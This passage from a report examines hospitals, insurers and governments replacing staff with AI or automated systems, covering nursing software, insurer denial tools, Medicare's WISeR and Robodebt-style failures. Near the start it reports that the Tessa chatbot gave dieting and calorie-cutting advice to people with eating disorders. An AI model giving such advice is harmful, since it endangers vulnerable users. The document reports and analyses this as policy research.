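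The best-documented failure involved a charity, not a hospital. In March 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionise, that it was closing the helpline. It would direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. The charity said Tessa was not a replacement, and that it was closing the helpline because of legal risk, long waits and a growing number of callers in crisis. The charity took Tessa offline at the end of May, after users reported that the chatbot had given them dieting advice, including how many calories to cut each day, which can be dangerous for someone with anorexia.

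The good evidence for Tessa came from a programme to prevent eating disorders, not from supporting people in crisis. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, an earlier version reduced their worries about weight and shape. That version gave replies that researchers had written in advance. NPR reported that the company running the chatbot had since added generative AI, a change the charity said it hadn't approved. The charity therefore offered the public a version that nobody had tested, while closing the service that people in crisis had been calling.

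### Cuts that need no layoffs

Hospitals can also reduce the human part of care by changing how they schedule and supervise the staff they keep. The most detailed account of this is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with Susan, an invented nurse whose day combines the experiences of several real nurses. Software has assigned her a shift she asked not to work, and she can't find anyone with the power to change it. A *virtual nurse*, who works remotely through a screen and whose name Susan never learns, interrupts her to send her to another room. Later, Susan checks AI-written chart summaries and treatment orders for errors.

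The report is advocacy as well as research, and the AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes its health research as "action-oriented". The evidence comes from focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all of them members of National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI. The report is useful for showing how AI can change nursing, but according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are.

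The hospital chain HCA Healthcare uses scheduling software called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals. Nurses said that it had made them work six shifts in a row and had once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA replied that its staff get 98% of their preferred shifts, and that the views of 16 union members are not a reasonable basis for judging the tool. But 98% is an average over millions of shifts, so a few nurses could still have had a terrible month.

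A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedule, which a team in Nashville controlled. But HCA says its nursing leaders can change or override schedules when patients need it. HCA could support this claim by publishing how often they do so.

Scheduling software affects how much time nurses have for questioning the AI that makes medical decisions, even though it makes none itself. If it assigns five nurses to a ward that used to have six, each patient gets 17% less nursing time. A nurse who had time last year to consider whether a sepsis alert was right may then simply start the fluids and move to the next patient.

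A nurse in Nevada said his hospital had replaced the sitters who watched patients at risk of falling with one remote worker, who watched several patients across five facilities. The hospital can still truthfully say that humans supervise these patients, but someone who watches 12 screens can give each only five minutes of attention an hour and can't physically steady a patient who starts to fall.

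AI-written orders save doctors time but create more work for nurses. If a doctor approves an AI-drafted order and the nurse who has to carry it out finds a mistake, the job of checking has moved to someone with less authority to change the order. Nobody counts the nurse's extra time, so the saving looks larger than it is.

A survey of 202 nurses by the market research firm Black Book in August 2026 suggests that this kind of shift is common. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026) reports that 63% said AI had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% spent more time checking or correcting its output. Only 38% felt safe overriding it. The sample is small, and dissatisfied nurses may have been more likely to respond. Still, if the 63% figure is roughly right, many hospitals that cut posts to pay for AI will do so without having freed up staff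 time.

### Shortages, paperwork and radiologists

Hospitals can reply that they often can't hire the staff unions want them to keep. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that US health officials, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Mehmet Oz, have promoted AI nurses for places without enough doctors and nurses. If a post would otherwise stay empty, AI replaces nobody and may give patients some help they wouldn't have had.

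Wells and Park deny that there is a nursing shortage. They point out that the United States has more than seven million licensed nurses and blame understaffing on cost-cutting. But many of those nurses have retired or work elsewhere. Both sides could be partly right if the country has enough nurses but too few who will accept the pay and conditions on offer. Hospitals could then reduce the shortage by paying more, if they can afford it.

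Whether AI fills a vacancy or replaces an existing employee helps show whether a staff shortage justifies its use. Montefiore and Mercy Health cut jobs that people were already doing, which a shortage can't justify unless the hospitals moved those staff to jobs they had been unable to fill. Even a vacancy is weak evidence of a shortage, because a hospital can leave a post open on purpose or close it, as Dartmouth Health did with 303 vacant posts.

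AI may also save clinicians time by doing their paperwork. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes a tool from Epic that records a nurse's conversation with a patient and enters details such as pain scores in the patient's record, for the nurse to review. If the tool works, this is a good use of AI.

The time savings measured so far are modest. In a randomised trial of two AI scribes with 238 doctors at UCLA Health, published in 2025, one tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10%, while the other made no clear difference. If a doctor spends a third of her day on notes, saving 10% of that time frees about 3% of the day. That might let her go home earlier or listen to a patient for longer, but it is far too little to make up for a 20% cut in staff. Newer tools may save more, and hospitals could measure how much before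 deciding how many staff they need.

Radiology is the standard example of a profession that AI was expected to replace but didn't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists has grown since, and Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) suggests that AI increased demand for them by making them more effective. The Mayo Clinic had about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*.

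The shortage may also last, because the number of radiologists and the demand for imaging are projected to grow at similar rates. In 2025 the Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body linked to the American College of Radiology, projected that the number of radiologists would rise by about 26% between 2023 and 2055 if training places did not increase, while demand for imaging would rise by 17% to 27%.

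These figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI will soon replace radiologists because it reads images well. They fit the second effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, in which demand for work rises as it gets cheaper. But an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway, so the growth doesn't show that AI increased demand. The growth also happened while a radiologist still had to sign nearly every reading. Katz wants to change that rule, and figures from the past decade don't show how many radiologists hospitals would keep without it.

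### What happens to patients afterwards

Hardly anyone has measured whether patients do better or worse after a hospital replaces staff with AI. Most trials of medical AI add a tool to an unchanged team. In the Kenyan clinics, for example, AI Consult helped clinical officers who all kept their jobs. Such a trial can show that a tool is useful, but not that a hospital using it can safely cut staff.

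MASAI is the main exception, because AI took over part of the radiologists' work and the researchers found no rise in cancers between screening rounds. This is good evidence that a health system can give up one of two human readers for most patients on a narrow, well-tested task, but not that it can give up the only reader, let alone the only person watching a heart monitor.

Much more evidence exists on hospitals that have fewer nurses for reasons unrelated to AI. Linda Aiken and colleagues studied more than 420,000 surgical patients in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (2014). Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of dying within 30 days. The study was observational, and hospitals with fewer nurses may differ in other ways that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. AI might also offset some of the harm by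 taking over part of the nurses' work. But given this result, a hospital that wants to use AI to assign more patients to each nurse should have to show that doing so is safe.

Even basic comparisons are missing for the American cases. Wells and Park note that little is known about whether AI tools save hospitals money. Montefiore could compare how many insurance denials it overturned before and after the layoffs, counting complicated cases separately. Mercy Health could replace its technicians one ward at a time and measure how long a nurse takes to reach a patient with a dangerous rhythm. Both studies would cost little and be far easier to do before the experienced staff have left.

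## How do health insurers and Medicare turn AI recommendations into decisions?

An insurer's software can often approve a treatment by itself, but a clinician usually has to sign a refusal. In the best-known American disputes, patients say that software had already made the decisions that insurers attribute to clinicians. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 or older or with disabilities, is now testing a system in which private companies use AI to review treatment requests and earn money when they refuse them.

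### From request to appeal

Suppose a doctor wants to implant a nerve stimulator in a patient with chronic pain, and the insurer requires prior authorization. The doctor's office sends a request with parts of the patient's record. The insurer's software picks out the diagnosis and earlier treatments and compares them with the coverage rules. If everything matches, the software may approve the request within seconds. Otherwise, a nurse or doctor who works for the insurer reviews it. If the insurer refuses the request, the patient's doctor can send more evidence, ask to speak to one of the insurer's doctors, or appeal.

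The reviewer's judgement can become a formality at any of these steps.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Request | The office leaves out the note that would justify the treatment, so the reviewer never sees it |
| Automated recommendation | The software lists the rules that the request fails, and the reviewer reads only the list |
| Human review | The insurer allows too little time to open the file, or sets targets that discourage overrides |
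| Refusal | The letter gives a standard reason, so the patient's doctor can't tell what evidence is missing |
| Appeal | The second reviewer relies on the first one's conclusion, or the patient never appeals |

Letting software approve requests but not refuse them makes sense, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. But reviewers then see only the requests that the software didn't approve. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 requests meet the rules and the software approves 700 of those 800. The reviewer gets the other 300 requests, of which 100 also meet the rules. If she refuses all 300 without reading them, she is right two times out of three, and the insurer still decides 90% of all requests correctly, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its human review had stopped working.

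Appeals correct some mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers. In 2025, these insurers refused more than 10% of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans. Patients won about half of their appeals, and nine out of ten in some plans. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't infer that half of all refusals were wrong. But few patients appeal, and many don't know that they can, so most refusals are never reviewed.

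The insurer of Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with bile duct cancer, paid for extensive tests to see whether she was eligible for a liver transplant, then refused several times to pay for the transplant. She appealed with the help of a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, eventually won, and received a new liver in May. Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on overtreatment, which may cost as much as $100 billion a year. Their trade association says they answer most requests in less than a day.

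### Predicted stays at UnitedHealth

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older patient may need weeks of care in a nursing home, and someone has to decide when the insurer will stop paying. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used a tool called *nH Predict* to estimate how long patients would stay. It compared details such as a patient's age, diagnosis and physical abilities with the records of millions of earlier patients. The estimate is useful for planning, but the average stay of similar patients can't show whether a particular patient can climb the stairs to her bedroom.

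In November 2023 the news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the tool's predictions, and later tightened the target to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Staff with such a target may be formally allowed to disagree with the tool, but they have a strong reason not to.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota that month. They allege that the insurer let the nH Predict tool override doctors' judgement even though patients won more than 90% of their appeals. Very few patients appealed, so that figure, even if it is right, doesn't measure the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, which it says depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

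In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether they did. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence.

In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, the subcommittee thought its data suggested that insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". The refusal rate more than doubled, but these figures don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from nH Predict rather than from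 other changes in how UnitedHealthcare reviewed requests.

### Batches of denials at Cigna

Cigna's *PxDx*, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", reviews bills for care patients have already received. It checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those that Cigna accepts as justifying the test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny.

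ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they denied over two months in 2022. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said he and his colleagues could sign off 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, speeds up payment for routine claims, and never stops anyone from getting care. Comparing insurance claims with a list is much simpler than using a language model, and some of those claims may have left a doctor little to judge. But patients can still end up with the bill, and a doctor who doesn't open a patient's file can't find out that the patient had an unusual but good reason for a test.

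Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead, again without deciding whether the allegations were true. Cigna's plans had said that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary, so in both lawsuits the patients rely on an insurer's promise that a person would decide.

### Medicare's test in six states

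UnitedHealth's tool affected people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (*WISeR*) model. It will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A different technology company reviews requests in each state.

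WISeR covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, some knee operations and devices for incontinence. WISeR excludes emergency care. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the selected treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

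Doctors may treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays. They can avoid review only by earning an exemption, which requires making at least ten requests and having 90% of them approved.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells companies to use both technology and clinicians to review requests. Before a company refuses a request, a clinician must confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

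A formal appeal is harder because Medicare allows one only after it denies a bill. A doctor who can't persuade the company has to perform the treatment, submit a bill that Medicare will deny, and then appeal. KFF puts the average cost of a nerve stimulator treatment at $17,200. Many doctors will hesitate to risk that much, and if they don't provide the treatment, the patient can't appeal because there is no denied bill.

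### What a company earns from a refusal

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. For each refusal that stands, the payment is

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is roughly what Medicare usually pays for that treatment in that area. The discount is the share of such bills that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because CMS doesn't want to pay for savings it was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

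If the benchmark for a nerve stimulator is $16,000 and the discount is 10%, the calculation starts from $14,400, and a quarter of that is $3,600.

| What the company does | What it earns |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 |
| Refuses it, with a high quality score | $3,600 |
| Refuses it, with a middling score | $3,420 |
| Refuses it, with the lowest score | $3,240 |
| Refuses it, then approves a resubmission made within 120 days | $0 |
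| Refuses it, but loses an appeal | $0, and CMS takes back anything it has already paid |

When a company has to reverse a refusal, it earns the same as if it had approved the request at the start, minus the cost of the extra work. If that work costs $75, refusing earns the company more on average than approving whenever the refusal has more than about a 2% chance of standing.

CMS points out in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that companies bear the cost of every resubmission, which should encourage them to get the first decision right. This argument is reasonable when the treatment is cheap. With a benchmark of $400 and the same discount, a refusal earns the company at most $90, and handling a resubmission would use up most of that. The argument is weak for an implant whose refusal earns the company $3,600.

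The quality multiplier is also a weak deterrent. A company paid $3,600 for each of 1,000 refusals could make up for the lowest possible score, which cuts payment by 10%, with 112 more refusals. But CMS can audit a company's decisions, withhold payment or remove it from the programme, and losing a contract would cost far more than the 10% cut. How well these powers protect patients depends on how many refused files the auditors read.

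The 120-day limit also leaves a gap, because a request that arrives after it counts as new. If a discouraged patient gives up and tries again five months later, the company can keep its payment for the first refusal even if it approves the second request.

### Refusals, delays and fewer treatments

Much of what the public knows about WISeR's first months comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records. EFF reported in September that two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy site that wants WISeR to end, reports that by 30 March, 47% of one Washington contractor's decisions were approvals. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the same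 site, reports that officials and the company in Texas estimated that 62% of requests there succeeded on the first try.

These rates don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose treatments it suspected doctors were overusing, and clinics that had never needed permission before may have sent incomplete requests. Companies can refuse a request for technical errors, and some patients refused for that reason would have got approval once their clinic fixed the paperwork.

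Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". Virtix Health says that technology doesn't issue denials and that clinicians review every refusal. Even if both statements are true, the software could still have a large influence on who gets treated, because it can determine which requests reach a clinician and what the clinician looks at first.

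The evidence of delay is clearer. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan after Virtix missed the 72-hour deadline. One request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS's findings concerned speed, not the accuracy of the AI. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington whose back pain was so severe that he couldn't walk. Virtix took three weeks to refuse his steroid injection, and approval took another four weeks.

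The rushed launch explains some of this. CMS announced WISeR only six months before it began. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling requests in Ohio, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. So the programme could be very strict in one state while a company in another planned to approve everything, and this difference had little to do with what patients needed.

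Patients have also received fewer of the selected treatments. In a research letter in *JAMA*, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other selected treatments by 19.5% in the first six months, relative to the rest of the country. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in treatments that didn't yet need permission, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

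Neprash said that the study can't yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The drop also doesn't measure how often AI or clinicians refused care, because some patients and doctors give up. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours each way for an injection in his spine every few months. This year his clinic needed extra visits for the paperwork, and he skipped one of them. To find out whether the missing care mattered, researchers would have to follow patients like Curry and record their pain, mobility and any other treatments they used instead.

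### The case for WISeR and the case against it

The government argues that WISeR protects taxpayers and patients. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors have warned of fraud. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the aim was to give people the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". CMS says that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules, and that licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal.

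CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an earlier test that required prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, and says it did not harm the quality of care or access to it. But GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) says that Medicare pays its usual bill-review contractors based on what the reviews cost. If Medicare paid for the ambulance reviews in the same way, the test shows that prior authorization can work when reviewers gain nothing from a refusal, whereas WISeR gives them something to gain.

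The argument from waste is strong for skin substitutes but much weaker for the other treatments in WISeR. Skin substitutes account for 83% of spending on these treatments, but only about 9% of the patients receive them. Most of the other patients get procedures for pain. Spending on the other treatments rose by 6.6% in five years, less than the 9.5% rise in Medicare's overall spending on outpatient and doctors' services. KFF also found that higher prices, which prior authorization can't lower, caused most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes. CMS has since cut what it pays for skin substitutes across the country, which doesn't burden patients seeking treatment for pain, and expects the cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%.

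Critics mostly object to paying companies for refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, in records EFF obtained, CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". Critics also doubt that a clinician's signature is enough protection, because of automation bias and heavy workloads. EFF released more records in October, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

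A refusal can be correct even when the reviewer has an incentive to refuse. Fee-for-service medicine creates the opposite incentive, since surgeons earn money by operating, and waste could go unchecked if reviewers were paid nothing for refusing unnecessary care. But CMS could pay the same amount for each review whatever the outcome, and add a bonus for decisions that independent clinicians later judged correct. CMS would still save money on wasteful care, and the review companies would have no financial reason to prefer a refusal.

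A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A three-week wait for permission, already bad for someone with back pain, could be fatal for someone with a fast-growing tumour.

### The attempt to stop it in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that CMS should have sent its WISeR notice to Congress before launching WISeR. GAO treated the notice as a *rule* under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel new rules by a special procedure. It rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance, because the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect which bills Medicare pays. GAO did not assess whether WISeR was good for patients.

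Opponents in the Senate used that procedure in July but lost the vote on whether to take up the matter by 46 to 50, so WISeR continues. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme in September 2025, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law it passed the following February.

### Does a required signature protect patients?

A growing number of states restrict how insurers use AI to refuse care. The best-known law is California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Under it, AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Any AI tool that an insurer uses in these reviews must also take account of the individual patient, not just data about groups.

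Other states word their rules differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Nebraska prohibits only denials based solely on AI. This is a much weaker rule, because a clinician who glances at the output and clicks "deny" has arguably supplied a second basis.

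Requiring a clinician to sign denials changes little by itself. Cigna's doctors signed their denials, WISeR already requires a clinician to confirm every refusal, and California required a licensed clinician to make these decisions long before SB 1120. The new law's requirement to consider the individual patient is more useful. A doctor can't do that while denying 50 claims in ten seconds, and an insurer isn't doing it when it refuses to pay for more nursing home care just because similar patients went home after 20 days.

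These laws also leave many patients unprotected. States generally can't regulate health plans that large employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Federal rules govern Medicare, so SB 1120 wouldn't protect people in WISeR even if CMS extended the programme to California.

No published study seems to have compared insurers' decisions before and after SB 1120, so it is unclear whether the laws reduce wrongful refusals. An insurer could comply by hiring more reviewers and giving them time to read each case, or by adding a box for its existing reviewers to tick. Regulators could tell these apart by requiring insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each refusal and how often reviewers override the software. They could also have independent clinicians check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

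## What happened when governments and companies replaced staff with automated systems?

Governments replaced officials with software well before language models existed, and inquiries, auditors and courts have since examined some of the results in detail. Three of the best-documented cases come from Australia, Michigan and Arkansas. Their systems, none of which was an LLM, followed fixed rules or sorted people into statistical categories to decide who owed the state money or how much care someone could have. There is less evidence about companies, and it is more mixed.

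### Robodebt in Australia

From 2004, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits reported with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. They did not investigate the rest because manual checks cost too much, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017).

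The department planned about 783,000 of these checks for 2016–17, 39 times as many. It could do this because software sent the letters and recipients had to find old payslips and enter their pay online, while the department stopped asking employers for records. If someone didn't reply or left gaps, the software filled in the missing pay by spreading the income on their tax record evenly over the period of employment. The scheme failed because of this method, called *income averaging*.

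Suppose a casual worker stays on an employer's books for a full year of 26 fortnights. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13, then has no shifts and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

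Glenn describes the case of Ms C, who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. The system calculated that she owed A$4,386.09. One employer had closed and another had put its records in storage. After she produced payslips and other evidence, staff reassessed the debt by hand and cut it to A$507.55. By then a debt collector had demanded the full amount, and she had told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress.

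Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. He also rejected the claim that the system had a 20% error rate. In about 20% of cases the department raised no debt after hearing from the person, much as under the old process. He was right that a letter asking for an explanation is not yet a mistaken debt, but his conclusion about accuracy accepted average income as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone.

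The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the Robodebt scheme's unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme.

In its May 2015 budget, the government expected a wider welfare package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging income might not comply with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. The scheme continued until November 2019, although a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging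 as a basis for debts.

The commission later estimated that the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The prime minister quoted these figures at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). A second class action settlement, approved by the court in June 2026, adds as much as A$548.5 million, bringing the net loss to roughly A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include money that people never owed as a cost to the government.

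Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that payments to victims whose claims are individually assessed should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that decided who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. It ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that a fault in importing data often led the system to accuse people based on incomplete information.

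A wrong payment is fraud only if the person meant to mislead the agency, which an investigator can ask about. According to the allegations that a federal appeals court set out in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS instead sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and treated anyone who didn't answer within ten days as having committed fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The plaintiffs also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, the mistake at the centre of Robodebt. The penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment, plus interest.

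MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a first state review found that 93% of the findings it checked were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reported reversing 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far in 2017, out of a group of about 28,000 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

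The two rates differ at least partly because staff were involved in many of the later cases. Robert Charette reported the final results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The agency had wrongly found fraud in 85% of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided alone, and in 44% of the 22,589 that involved some human contact. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused about 10,000 people.

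People who appealed had to wait, and the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That autumn, the unemployment agency said employees would start to double-check the system's findings. In a later audit, auditors still wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

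### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas case is closest to medicine. A state programme pays for carers to help people with severe physical disabilities wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to assess each person and judge how many hours of help they needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours. Nurses still asked the assessment questions, but the algorithm used the answers to place each person in one of a fixed set of categories, which determined their hours.

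The people who sued alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her disability had not lessened, Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018. Lecher also reported that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for hundreds of people and lowering hours for most of them. The error was discovered only because the patients' lawyers examined the system in detail.

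State officials defended the algorithm as more consistent than nurses. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two nurses may well give the same patient different numbers of care hours, and a patient whose nurse is strict has a fair complaint. But the nurse who visited Dobbs could see that she needed more help and could not give it to her.

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours. It agreed that they were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. A judge struck down the rule the next year because the department hadn't given the public proper notice. Because the patients won on procedure, the courts never had to decide how accurate an algorithm must be before it can replace a nurse.

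### Who has to prove what

Australia budgeted for the savings from Robodebt before it had tested whether the debts were real. Once a government has budgeted for savings, every careful check looks like a cost. Asking employers for pay records would have reduced the expected savings both by taking staff time and by showing that many of the debts didn't exist. The royal commission found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Arkansas fits this pattern less well because its officials argued mainly from consistency.

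In all three cases, the person affected had to do the work that officials had stopped doing. This changes the result even if the evidence stays the same. For example, a payslip from 2013 might no longer exist. Under the old Australian process, officials had to drop the case if they couldn't establish a debt, but under the new one, the person had to pay unless they could disprove it.

This work often fell to the people least able to do it. Australia kept some groups out of the fully automated process, such as people with a recorded psychiatric illness. But Glenn pointed out that the department had designed these records for managing jobseekers, so they could miss someone who fell ill later or, like Ms C, became unwell because of the debt.

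The error rates of these systems don't carry over to LLMs. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case that met the same conditions, so the government could later find the affected debts and cancel them. An LLM can handle two similar cases differently, which makes its mistakes harder to find and undo. But an LLM could read a crumpled payslip or understand a message like "I only worked until March", which Robodebt's online form couldn't.

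Organisations can save money by treating silence as agreement, and this could happen in medicine too. A hospital would be doing this if it let a prescription change take effect unless the patient objected. Medicare's WISeR programme at least requires a clinician to confirm each refusal of coverage, a check that Robodebt and MiDAS lacked.

### Green's case against human oversight

After failures like these, governments often promise that a person will stay in charge. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such promises can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals, court cases and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means (as European data-protection law does), 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input.

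His first objection is that people are bad at the job these policies give them. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match.

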